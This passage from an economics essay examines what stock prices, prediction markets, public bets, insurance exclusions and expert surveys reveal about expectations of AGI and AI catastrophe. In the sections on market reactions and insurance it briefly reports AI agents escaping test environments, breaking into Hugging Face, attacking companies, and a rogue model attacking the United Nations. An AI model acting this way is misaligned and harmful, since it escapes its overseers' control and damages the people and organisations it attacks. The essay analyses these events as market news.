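Prices have since moved towards the second row. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion by June 2026. The same calculation now gives it a nearly 1% chance of capturing a tenth of AGI's value, up from about 0.004% (author's arithmetic). Chipmakers' shares were up 57% for the year in mid-September, even after a sharp fall, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Shares in software companies, which AI might replace, had fallen a third from their peak by February, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* (2026).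 Real interest rates have also risen.

But an ordinary computing boom would produce the same pattern. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $96 billion. Two years of sales at that rate would exceed the company's market value in May 2023, so a buyer who paid 173 times earnings then could have done very well without thinking about AGI.

### How fear can raise the price of AI stocks

An investor might also buy AI stocks because she dreads what AI will do to her. *Hedging the Singularity* models this as follows:

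1. Each year there is a small chance of a sudden leap in AI, which the paper calls a singularity. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it also falls by half. Her consumption drops to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was.
2. Most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. She would like to own some of those companies as insurance, but she can't buy founders' stakes, or shares in companies that nobody has started yet.
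3. She can buy AI stocks on the public market. In the leap, their part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends become 3.2 times as large. Dividends on other stocks become only 1.2 times as large.
4. She is poorer after the leap, so she values an extra dollar more. With γ = 4, it is worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times as much to her as before.
5. AI stocks therefore pay most when she most needs the money, and she is willing to pay extra for them today.

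The table shows how many times its yearly dividend each kind of stock costs in the model.

| Yearly chance of a leap | Share of leaps that kill everyone | AI stocks | Other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the investor's fear that a leap would shrink her share of consumption. If she kept her share and so became 50% richer in the leap, AI stocks would cost about 9.1 times their dividends and other stocks about 8.8, even with a 1% chance of a leap each year (author's arithmetic). Extinction risk narrows the gap because AI stocks get more of their value from what happens after a leap than other stocks do.

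Two investors could pay the same high price for AI stocks for opposite reasons, one because she expects AI to make everyone rich and the other because she expects to lose her job to AI. The model doesn't show how common the second kind of investor is. Its inputs are assumptions, and it is compared with real prices only loosely, using the fact that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has gained about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster profit growth could explain that difference even if no investors were afraid of AI. Better evidence would be that people whose jobs are most exposed to AI buy more AI stocks than similar people in safer jobs.

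AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests for the draft to pass. He chose the best of five drafts, had the agents revise it and corrected a handful of errors by hand. In a preface he wrote himself, he warns that one of the three propositions, about when people would block AI development, is wrong as stated because of a flaw in his instructions. The prices in the table follow from the model's equations (author's check), so the doubts about them are about the model's assumptions.

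### What data-center spending implies about growth

Managers also reveal their expectations by how much they invest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the figure at $755 billion for 2026, based mainly on company forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how productive AI would have to become to make this investment worthwhile.

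Their reasoning is that a company keeps adding data centers until the last one only just earns back its cost. If AI becomes more productive, more data centers are worth building, and in their model the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. The size of the jump in productivity is then

jump = (investment from 2024 to 2027 ÷ starting capital + 1 − d) ÷ (1 + 3d)

where d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Wachter and Wachter set d at 25%. At that rate, the $155 billion spent in 2022 would just maintain capital of $620 billion, which they take as the starting amount. Investment over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, so productivity in the AI sector must rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

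They then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The spending data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The larger growth figures therefore show what further jumps would do, but are little evidence of how likely companies think those jumps are. Even the 5% is large compared with some forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years.

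From stock prices, they infer a 4% chance each year after 2030 that productivity jumps to 2.7 times its previous level. Dividends are about 1% of share prices, and they assume investors require a return of about 8%, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of that jump gives average growth of 0.04 × 1.7, or about 7%.

This last estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Companies also return cash to investors by buying back their own shares, and counting that cash would reduce the growth needed to justify the price. If buybacks were worth another 1.5% of share prices a year, the 4% would fall to about 3.2% (author's arithmetic). The calculation also holds the required return fixed. Later in the paper, Wachter and Wachter let returns vary with expected growth, and the ratio of the stock market's value to consumption is then 49.5 in every scenario. If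 that version is right, it is impossible to infer how much growth investors expect from the market's overall valuation.

The same part of the paper gives another reason why interest rates could stay low during an AI boom. If growth comes in rare jumps, investors save as a precaution against the years without one. With γ = 3, the safe real rate rises by only about half a percentage point even after AI dominates the economy and long-run growth averages 7% a year. The extra return investors demand on stocks rises by about three points. If no further jumps arrive by 2030, the safe rate is less than 0.2 points higher than it would be without AI.

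Wachter and Wachter point out that managers may be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also overbuild because each hopes to win the whole market. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it would be the only survivor. The required jump ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Also, three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast or an estimate, and the companies can cancel projects.

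Spending on this scale undercuts one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's arguments. They took Alphabet's restraint as a sign that insiders doubted AGI, but Alphabet invested $32 billion in 2023 and expects to invest about $180 billion in 2026. Still, a company can invest this much without expecting an intelligence explosion, just as a lender can finance data-center builders without expecting one. The model also leaves out extinction.

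### The fear that AI would work too well

Investors had worried for years that AI companies might not live up to their share prices. In early 2026 some began to worry that AI might do well enough to take business from other companies. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that seemed at risk, Fortune (2026) reported. The software company AppLovin lost 19.7% of its value, although its profits had beaten analysts' expectations.

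Ten days later, a small firm called Citrini Research published a 7,000-word story set in June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, those workers have cut their spending, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%, according to ForkLog's *Citrini Research Predicts Economic Collapse Due to AI* (2026). Citrini called the story a scenario, not a prediction.

The S&P 500 fell by about 1% the next day, 23 February, and the Dow Jones index fell by 1.7%. IBM dropped 13%. Many of the companies named in the story fell, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9% (Small 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*). DePorre (2026), a market commentator, called the story the main reason for the selling.

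The week's dip had other plausible causes. Software shares had been falling for weeks, and investors were trying to work out the effects of changes to US tariffs. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) links IBM's fall to new features in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

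If the story did move prices, it did so with an argument that anyone could have put together from public information. Investors who had already considered that argument would have had little reason to sell, unless they expected others to panic. A small change in beliefs could have been enough to move prices. If investors thought they would lose 38% in the scenario, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in its probability would explain a 1% fall (author's arithmetic).

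Many professionals were unconvinced. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the value of companies with many office workers. With answers weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain. One panelist, Anil Kashyap, objected that large organizations could not change nearly as fast as Citrini imagined.

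### Nvidia's chief declares AGI

Over the first weekend of September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. When US markets reopened on Tuesday, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%.

Investors who believed that AGI had just arrived and would need enormous numbers of chips would have had an obvious reason to buy Nvidia. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that traders instead sold Nvidia to buy the companies that depend most on OpenAI, because Astra had put OpenAI ahead of its rivals for the first time in about a year. Nvidia is so big that few expect it to grow much faster. Huang had also declared that AGI had arrived twice before, most recently in March, after which Nvidia fell 0.3%. Tuesday's trading is therefore better evidence of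 which AI company investors expected to win than of how soon they expected AI to transform the economy.

### Trading on news of danger

Amodei's call for a slowdown, published on Saturday 12 September, was a better test because its warning of danger reached nearly every investor at once. On Monday, chipmakers' shares fell by 5.9% on average and Nvidia's fell by 3.4%. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, reports that South Korea's main index fell by 3.3% and SoftBank's shares by 10.7%.

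The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, and more of its stocks rose than fell. The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday gained between 4% and 7.4%. Health companies rose 1.35%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

The ten-year Treasury yield also briefly passed 5% that day for the first time since 2023, oil prices rose, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates on Wednesday. Over the weekend, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that the company would probably not go public until 2027, which alone could account for much of SoftBank's fall.

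Two weeks later, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after another incident. On Monday 28 September, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix fell by more than 4% and Germany's Infineon by about 1%, according to finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026). The article also mentions tension in the Middle East and a report that China might let its companies buy a new Nvidia chip. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) linked the day's losses in New York to the war between the United States and Iran and to AI, after news that a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations.

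In July, it became public that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The news may have moved prices at the time, but it didn't end the boom. Chipmakers' shares were still up more than 50% for the year in mid-September.

### Lost business or catastrophe

A slowdown in AI would reduce demand for chips and give software companies more time before AI can replace their products. Investors who cared only about profits would therefore have sold chipmakers and bought software companies after Amodei's essay, which is what happened. Analysts mostly discussed it in those terms. According to Dow Jones's *MÄRKTE USA/Schwach* (2026), Deutsche Bank said the key question for markets was whether this was the first sign that the AI investment boom might be weakening.

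A greater fear of extinction should affect prices differently. It might hurt AI stocks most, as in Chen's model, but it gives nobody a reason to pay more for any stock. Most stocks rose that day, which would be hard to explain if that fear had increased a lot. If the whole 0.48% fall in the S&P 500 came from a higher chance that everyone would die within a year or so, that chance rose by about half a percentage point. If the danger was ten years away, the chance rose by about 0.7 points, using the share in the first example (author's arithmetic). Good news for some companies could have hidden a slightly larger increase.

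Investors also showed no clear sign of preparing for a disaster they might survive. Halperin has suggested that fear of AI could drive them out of stocks and into Treasuries and gold. In early trading on 14 September, gold was down 1.6% and the ten-year Treasury yield was up 0.01 percentage points, which means Treasury prices had slipped too. This is weak evidence, because the expected increase in interest rates would have pushed both prices down anyway.

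The essay is also an imperfect test of whether investors take the risk of extinction seriously, because it warned of danger but also made a slowdown more likely, especially once Altman and Musk had endorsed it. An investor who was already worried could have found it reassuring. A better test would be an unexpected disclosure that AI agents had escaped control, with no promise of a remedy.

Some investors did trade on a more familiar danger, cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* reports that cybersecurity stocks rose after Amodei's warning, because companies may spend more to protect themselves from attacks by AI. It also quotes Giuseppe Sette of the investment software firm Reflexivity, who guessed that something had frightened the three executives and that someone had stopped it "just before disaster struck". He still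 expected no major slowdown, because China was in the race.

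## Prediction markets, private bets and insurance on AI outcomes

A company's share price depends on many things besides AI, such as competition and interest rates, so contracts that pay out on a single event should be easier to interpret. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 30 cents means roughly that traders put the chance at 30%. This works well enough for elections, but it can't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

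### Why a price can't reveal the chance of extinction

A contract that pays if everyone dies is worthless because the winner never collects. Turning the contract around doesn't help. Suppose it pays $1 in ten years if humanity survives, and savings earn 4% a year (author's arithmetic):

- A trader who thinks extinction is impossible will pay up to 68 cents, because 68 cents in savings would also grow to $1.
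- A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 50% faces the same choice. If humanity survives, the contract and the savings both give her $1. If it doesn't, money is useless to her either way. She will also pay up to 68 cents.

The contract is equivalent to a safe bond. The second trader may prefer to spend her money now, and if enough people did so, interest rates would rise and the contract would get cheaper. But ordinary safe bonds would get cheaper by the same proportion, so the contract's price would add no information to bond yields. Someone who saw that the contract cost the same as a ten-year bond might wrongly conclude that traders put the risk at zero.

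To get around the problem, the optimist can pay the pessimist in advance, or the two can bet on something that would happen before the danger arrives.

### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan (2017), an economist, announced the best-known bet of the first kind. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*:

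- Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start.
- Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030.
- If any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, the world has not ended.
- If either man dies in the meantime, his heirs take his place.

Caplan sees this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since $100 would double by 2030 at that rate anyway. For Yudkowsky, it is a loan at 5.5%. He repays it only if humanity survives, but that is true of any loan, so if a bank would lend to him at a lower real rate, he should borrow from the bank instead, however likely he thinks extinction is.

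The bet is therefore evidence of someone's beliefs only if he can't easily borrow elsewhere. If such a person would normally pay a real interest rate of at most 3%, he should accept Caplan's terms only if he thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is above about 27% (author's arithmetic). Even this inference is weak, because the bet involved only $100. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms include a joke that Yudkowsky wants to use this record to save the world.

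Caplan made a similar bet in 2026, which he describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Since Caplan would double his money in less than four years, Colbourn is paying a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. For this bet to be worthwhile, the same borrower would need to put the chance of extinction above about 44%.

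Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the few years they have left, and he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to people who think extinction is nearly certain. It is weaker against someone who puts the risk at 10%, because that person would gain very little by borrowing to spend more now.

Lenders may also refuse to take the other side of these bets. In an online discussion, *Betting on bad futures*, one commenter argues that nobody would lend to someone who expects the world to end, because she will have spent everything by the predicted date. Another replies that she could still work to pay off the debt, though she might go bankrupt instead. A lender who sees a 20% chance of default will want 25% more in repayment, so the terms of a large bet would reflect doubts about repayment as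 well as beliefs about extinction.

### Betting on explosive growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count.

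The odds imply a probability of 20%, but neither side has to believe that figure. If they care only about the money, MacAskill's side should put the chance above 20% and Moll's side below it. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. If he thinks such a charity would need money most during a takeoff, he could sensibly accept the bet even if he put the chance somewhat below 20%.

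The bet settles as soon as official figures show the growth, so the winners are much more likely to still be able to use the money. It also covers an event whose probability would barely affect bond yields. If investors saw a 20% chance of one such year and normal growth otherwise, the ten-year real rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points with γ = 1 (author's arithmetic).

Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if the economy changes enough in either direction by the end of 2044. The bet therefore reflects how dramatic the two men expect AI's effects to be, but gives little evidence of whether either expects abundance or disaster.

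All these bets depend on the loser being able and willing to pay. Moll and MacAskill put no money in escrow and rely on each other's honor. A trader on an exchange must expect the exchange, the courts and property rights to survive the event she is betting on. Suppose every trader puts the chance of a takeoff at 40% but thinks a winning contract would pay in only 70% of takeoffs. Ignoring interest, a contract on a takeoff is worth 28 cents and a contract against it is worth 60 cents. Dividing the first price by the sum of the two gives an implied probability of 32%, rather than 40% (author's arithmetic). This gap grows as traders expect a takeoff to be more disruptive.

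### What traders expect companies to announce

The real-money contracts on AGI mostly avoid this problem, because they pay out when a company announces AGI, and the world could still look normal the next day. The table shows Kalshi prices from two pages on the trading app Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*.

| Event | Date of prices | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
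|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | 15% | 26% | – | 44% | – |
| Any company announces AGI | June 2026 | – | – | 64% | 71% | 73% |

To settle the second contract, a company only has to state officially and explicitly that it has achieved AGI. Nobody has to test the system, but phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count. A small company could make the claim for publicity, which may partly explain why the price is so much higher than for OpenAI alone. Jensen Huang's declaration in September that OpenAI had achieved AGI should not count, because Huang runs Nvidia. Resolution rules often matter this much. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* raises the question of whether a contract on Iran's supreme leader losing power would technically have settled if he had got stuck in an elevator and missed a meeting.

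The prices in the table also imply an odd drop in the yearly chance that a company announces AGI. The chance is 19% during 2029 if no company has announced it by the start of that year, but only 7% during 2030 if there is still no announcement by the start of 2030 (author's arithmetic). Traders may think a company that hasn't claimed AGI by 2030 will be in no hurry to do so. Or too few people may trade the later dates to keep the prices consistent.

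The equivalent contract on Polymarket has little money in it. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged $78,000, or about $155 each, on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, according to Struct, a site that tracks such trades. By comparison, a contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June had attracted $3.15 million. The 2025 version of the AGI contract had 1,000 traders and $358,000 in trades, and Struct shows people selling it for a tenth of a cent near its end.

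Traders are much keener to bet on what AI companies will do in the next few weeks than on AGI. Bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, and companies are trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. A lack of interest in AI therefore doesn't explain why the AGI market is tiny. The long wait for payment probably explains part of it, since money tied up in a contract that settles in 2031 can't earn a profit elsewhere.

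### Forecasts without money

Forecasters on Metaculus compete for accuracy rather than money. Their question on general AI, which Andrews and Farboodi used to sort model releases, requires a system to pass demanding tests, so an announcement isn't enough. In early 2026 they gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020 their median forecast was about fifty years away.

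In late July 2026, Metaculus listed a median forecast of October 2032 for general AI, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass an easier set of tests, was August 2028. The general-AI date had moved only slightly closer since the start of the year, though it had moved by decades since 2020.

Kalshi's traders put the chance of an announcement of general AI before 2029 at 64%, more than twice what Metaculus forecasters had given for general AI itself by about the same date. The two groups could still agree about the technology, because a trader who thinks companies will exaggerate can buy the Kalshi contract while expecting no system to pass the Metaculus tests until the 2030s.

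Forecasters on Metaculus don't stake money, so they don't have to tie up savings for years, and rich participants can't dominate the result. But correctly predicting extinction still brings no reward, because nobody would be alive to benefit from a good forecasting record. People who enjoy forecasting AI are also unlikely to be typical investors, so a Metaculus median is poor evidence of what the owners of stocks and bonds believe.

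### Which AI losses insurers will cover

Insurers have much more at stake than Polymarket traders, and they must decide which AI losses to cover. Three large American insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard policies for companies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim linked to the use of AI, even if AI is only one part of a product, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

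Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording for much of the US insurance market, published exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One excludes claims for bodily injury and for harm caused by advertising, such as defamation. Another excludes advertising and personal-injury claims but leaves physical harm covered. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked whether they were still covered. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with data on AI risk, said insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

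Cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. MSIG, QBE and Beazley reviewed their policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. The law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026) that few cyber policies had exclusions that would have denied cover to a victim like Hugging Face.

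Insurance cover for AI losses can still be limited. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of cover for an AI claim. It may get nothing if its own AI agent deletes its data using a valid password, because many policies cover only damage by an unauthorized intruder.

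Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers developers and users against a model's errors, and the specialist Armilla tests a client's models before agreeing to insure them. Armilla won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health apps, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte expects AI insurance to bring in up to $4.8 billion a year in premiums by 2032, about a third of what cyber insurance was worth in 2025.

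### Ordinary lawsuits and very large losses

The cases behind the exclusions involve expensive but familiar kinds of claims. A Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot made up. By October 2025, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for AI risks while facing copyright claims that could reach billions, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The Decoder reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* that insurers feared enormous jury awards.

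Insurers also worry about one faulty model harming thousands of clients at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by the same mistake at one AI provider. Insurance relies on pooling independent losses, but much of the economy now depends on a few models. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen similarly concludes in a study, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, that insurers can cover limited errors with clear causes but will struggle with failures that hit many firms together.

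Insurers that exclude AI risks fear a financial disaster that people would survive. They have no reason to exclude extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Even for survivable disasters, an insurer's prices can't reflect losses larger than it can pay. An insurer with $10 billion would go bankrupt after either a $20 billion loss or a $2 trillion one, so its owners have little financial reason to care which is more likely.

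Anthropic made much the same point in its IPO filing. It warned that after a catastrophic AI incident, any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise needed, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anyone who read it before buying shares saw the claim that AI could destroy humanity, though companies list so many risks in these filings that investors may skim them.

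### Catastrophe bonds

When a risk is too big for insurers, they can pass some of it to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. The buyers earn extra interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Eling's study suggests that such tools could become more important for AI risks.

The catastrophe bonds now under discussion mostly protect the buildings that house AI. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that insurers have considered bonds worth up to $1 billion for data centers, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. The market for these bonds was still at an early stage in September 2026, according to *Ομόλογα καταστροφών* in the Greek outlet newmoney. The insured property at a single large site can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion, while all the catastrophe bonds in the world total about $66 billion. Some recent bonds cover both natural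 disasters and cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), but no bond against a catastrophe caused by AI itself seems to have come to market.

Such a bond would be unusually informative about how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Suppose buyers lose everything if AI causes more than $100 billion of damage in a year, and the bond yields six percentage points more than a Treasury bond of the same maturity. Buyers would then be acting as if the yearly chance of such damage were at most about 6%, and probably less, because they would want some of the extra yield as compensation for taking the risk (author's arithmetic). The extra yield would reflect only the risk of AI disasters that investors survive, because extinction would wipe out both bonds.

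## Surveys of what AI specialists, economists, investors and the public expect

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly what they expect from AI, including whether they think it will kill everyone, a belief that no financial contract can reveal. But respondents usually have no money at stake, and they may not be the people who own stocks and bonds.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts work at AI companies or study AI policy at think tanks. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Halperin, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on AI and interest rates, is a co-author.

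Few of the experts are likely to have answered carelessly, since the survey took eight hours on average and paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) completed it, and someone who spends a working day on questions about AI is probably more interested in it than most economists are. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited, but this doesn't correct for interest in AI.

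### How capable each group expects AI to be by 2030

Respondents read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can review a research literature as well as a good PhD student, and complete half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Under moderate progress, AI works as a collaborator. It can complete almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people.
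- Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or even days, and write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but companies don't need to be using it yet.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the average economist gave slow AI progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. AI experts also considered rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios. They put a combined 62% on moderate or rapid progress, according to a summary of the study. The economists' figure was 61%, so the two groups hardly differ on how fast they expect AI to improve.

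Respondents judged which description would fit best, so "rapid" also includes futures in which AI far exceeds that description. The average economist therefore gives at most a 14% chance of superintelligence by 2030.

### What rapid progress would do to growth

The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth, both overall and on the assumption that AI progress is rapid.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
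|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US growth averaged about 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, so the typical respondent expects AI to make little visible difference. Economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. But even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% growth is less than a fifth of the 30% growth in the explosive scenarios that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish considered.

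The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Some economists pointed out that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build. Others expected an aging population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Some also doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

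A small chance of a dramatic outcome matters for asset prices but may not show up in a median forecast. An economist who saw a 10% chance of 30% growth could still give 2.5% as her median. Karger and colleagues therefore also asked respondents for the growth rate they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the economists' median answer was 7%. Multiplying that 10% by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance of rapid progress followed by growth above 7% (author's arithmetic).

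The forecasts also bear on whether AI could lower interest rates by making bond buyers poorer. Economists expect owners of capital to gain most. Under rapid progress, they expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%. But they also expect the median household's income to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, after inflation. If economists are right, the typical household would still gain, though less than the rich, so this effect on interest rates should be weaker than in Maresca's 2026 model.

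### What economists disagree about

A quarter of the economists put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. To find out how much such differences matter, Karger and colleagues split the variation in the forecasts into four parts.

A simulation picks an economist at random, then a scenario using her probabilities, then a growth rate from the range she gave for that scenario. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates, and the table shows where that spread comes from. The last column shows the same breakdown for the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

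| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Adults in the labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what would happen within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

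Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics but disagree about AI progress.

The arithmetic behind this result shows what it depends on. Karger and colleagues combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. With two scenarios, the variance that comes from not knowing which will occur is

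p(1 − p)d²

where p is the chance of rapid progress and d is how much faster the economy would grow under it. The economists' median forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid, which makes d about one percentage point. With p = 14%, the variance is about 0.11. The total variance is 2.23, so the choice of scenario explains about 5% of it, as in the table.

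If economists instead expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, and nothing else changed, uncertainty about which scenario occurs would account for about 98% of the spread under the same formula. An economist who gave rapid progress a 20% chance rather than 6.7% would then expect 3.7 percentage points more growth on average. With the forecasts they actually gave, the difference is 0.13 points (author's arithmetic). Economists disagree about AI capabilities but expect the outcome to make little difference to growth.

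Some of the disagreement that the table counts as economic may be about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could read the same description and imagine different AI abilities. The scenarios also stop in 2030. If one economist expects AI to stall after that and another expects superintelligence by 2040, their forecasts for 2045–49 will differ, and the calculation will count the difference as economic.

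### Whether economists are merely uninformed

Economists expect about as much AI progress by 2030 as AI experts do, so their modest growth forecasts aren't simply the result of having missed the progress in AI. Assuming rapid progress should have removed the effect of any ignorance about AI's abilities up to 2030, but it raised their growth forecast for 2045–49 by only one percentage point.

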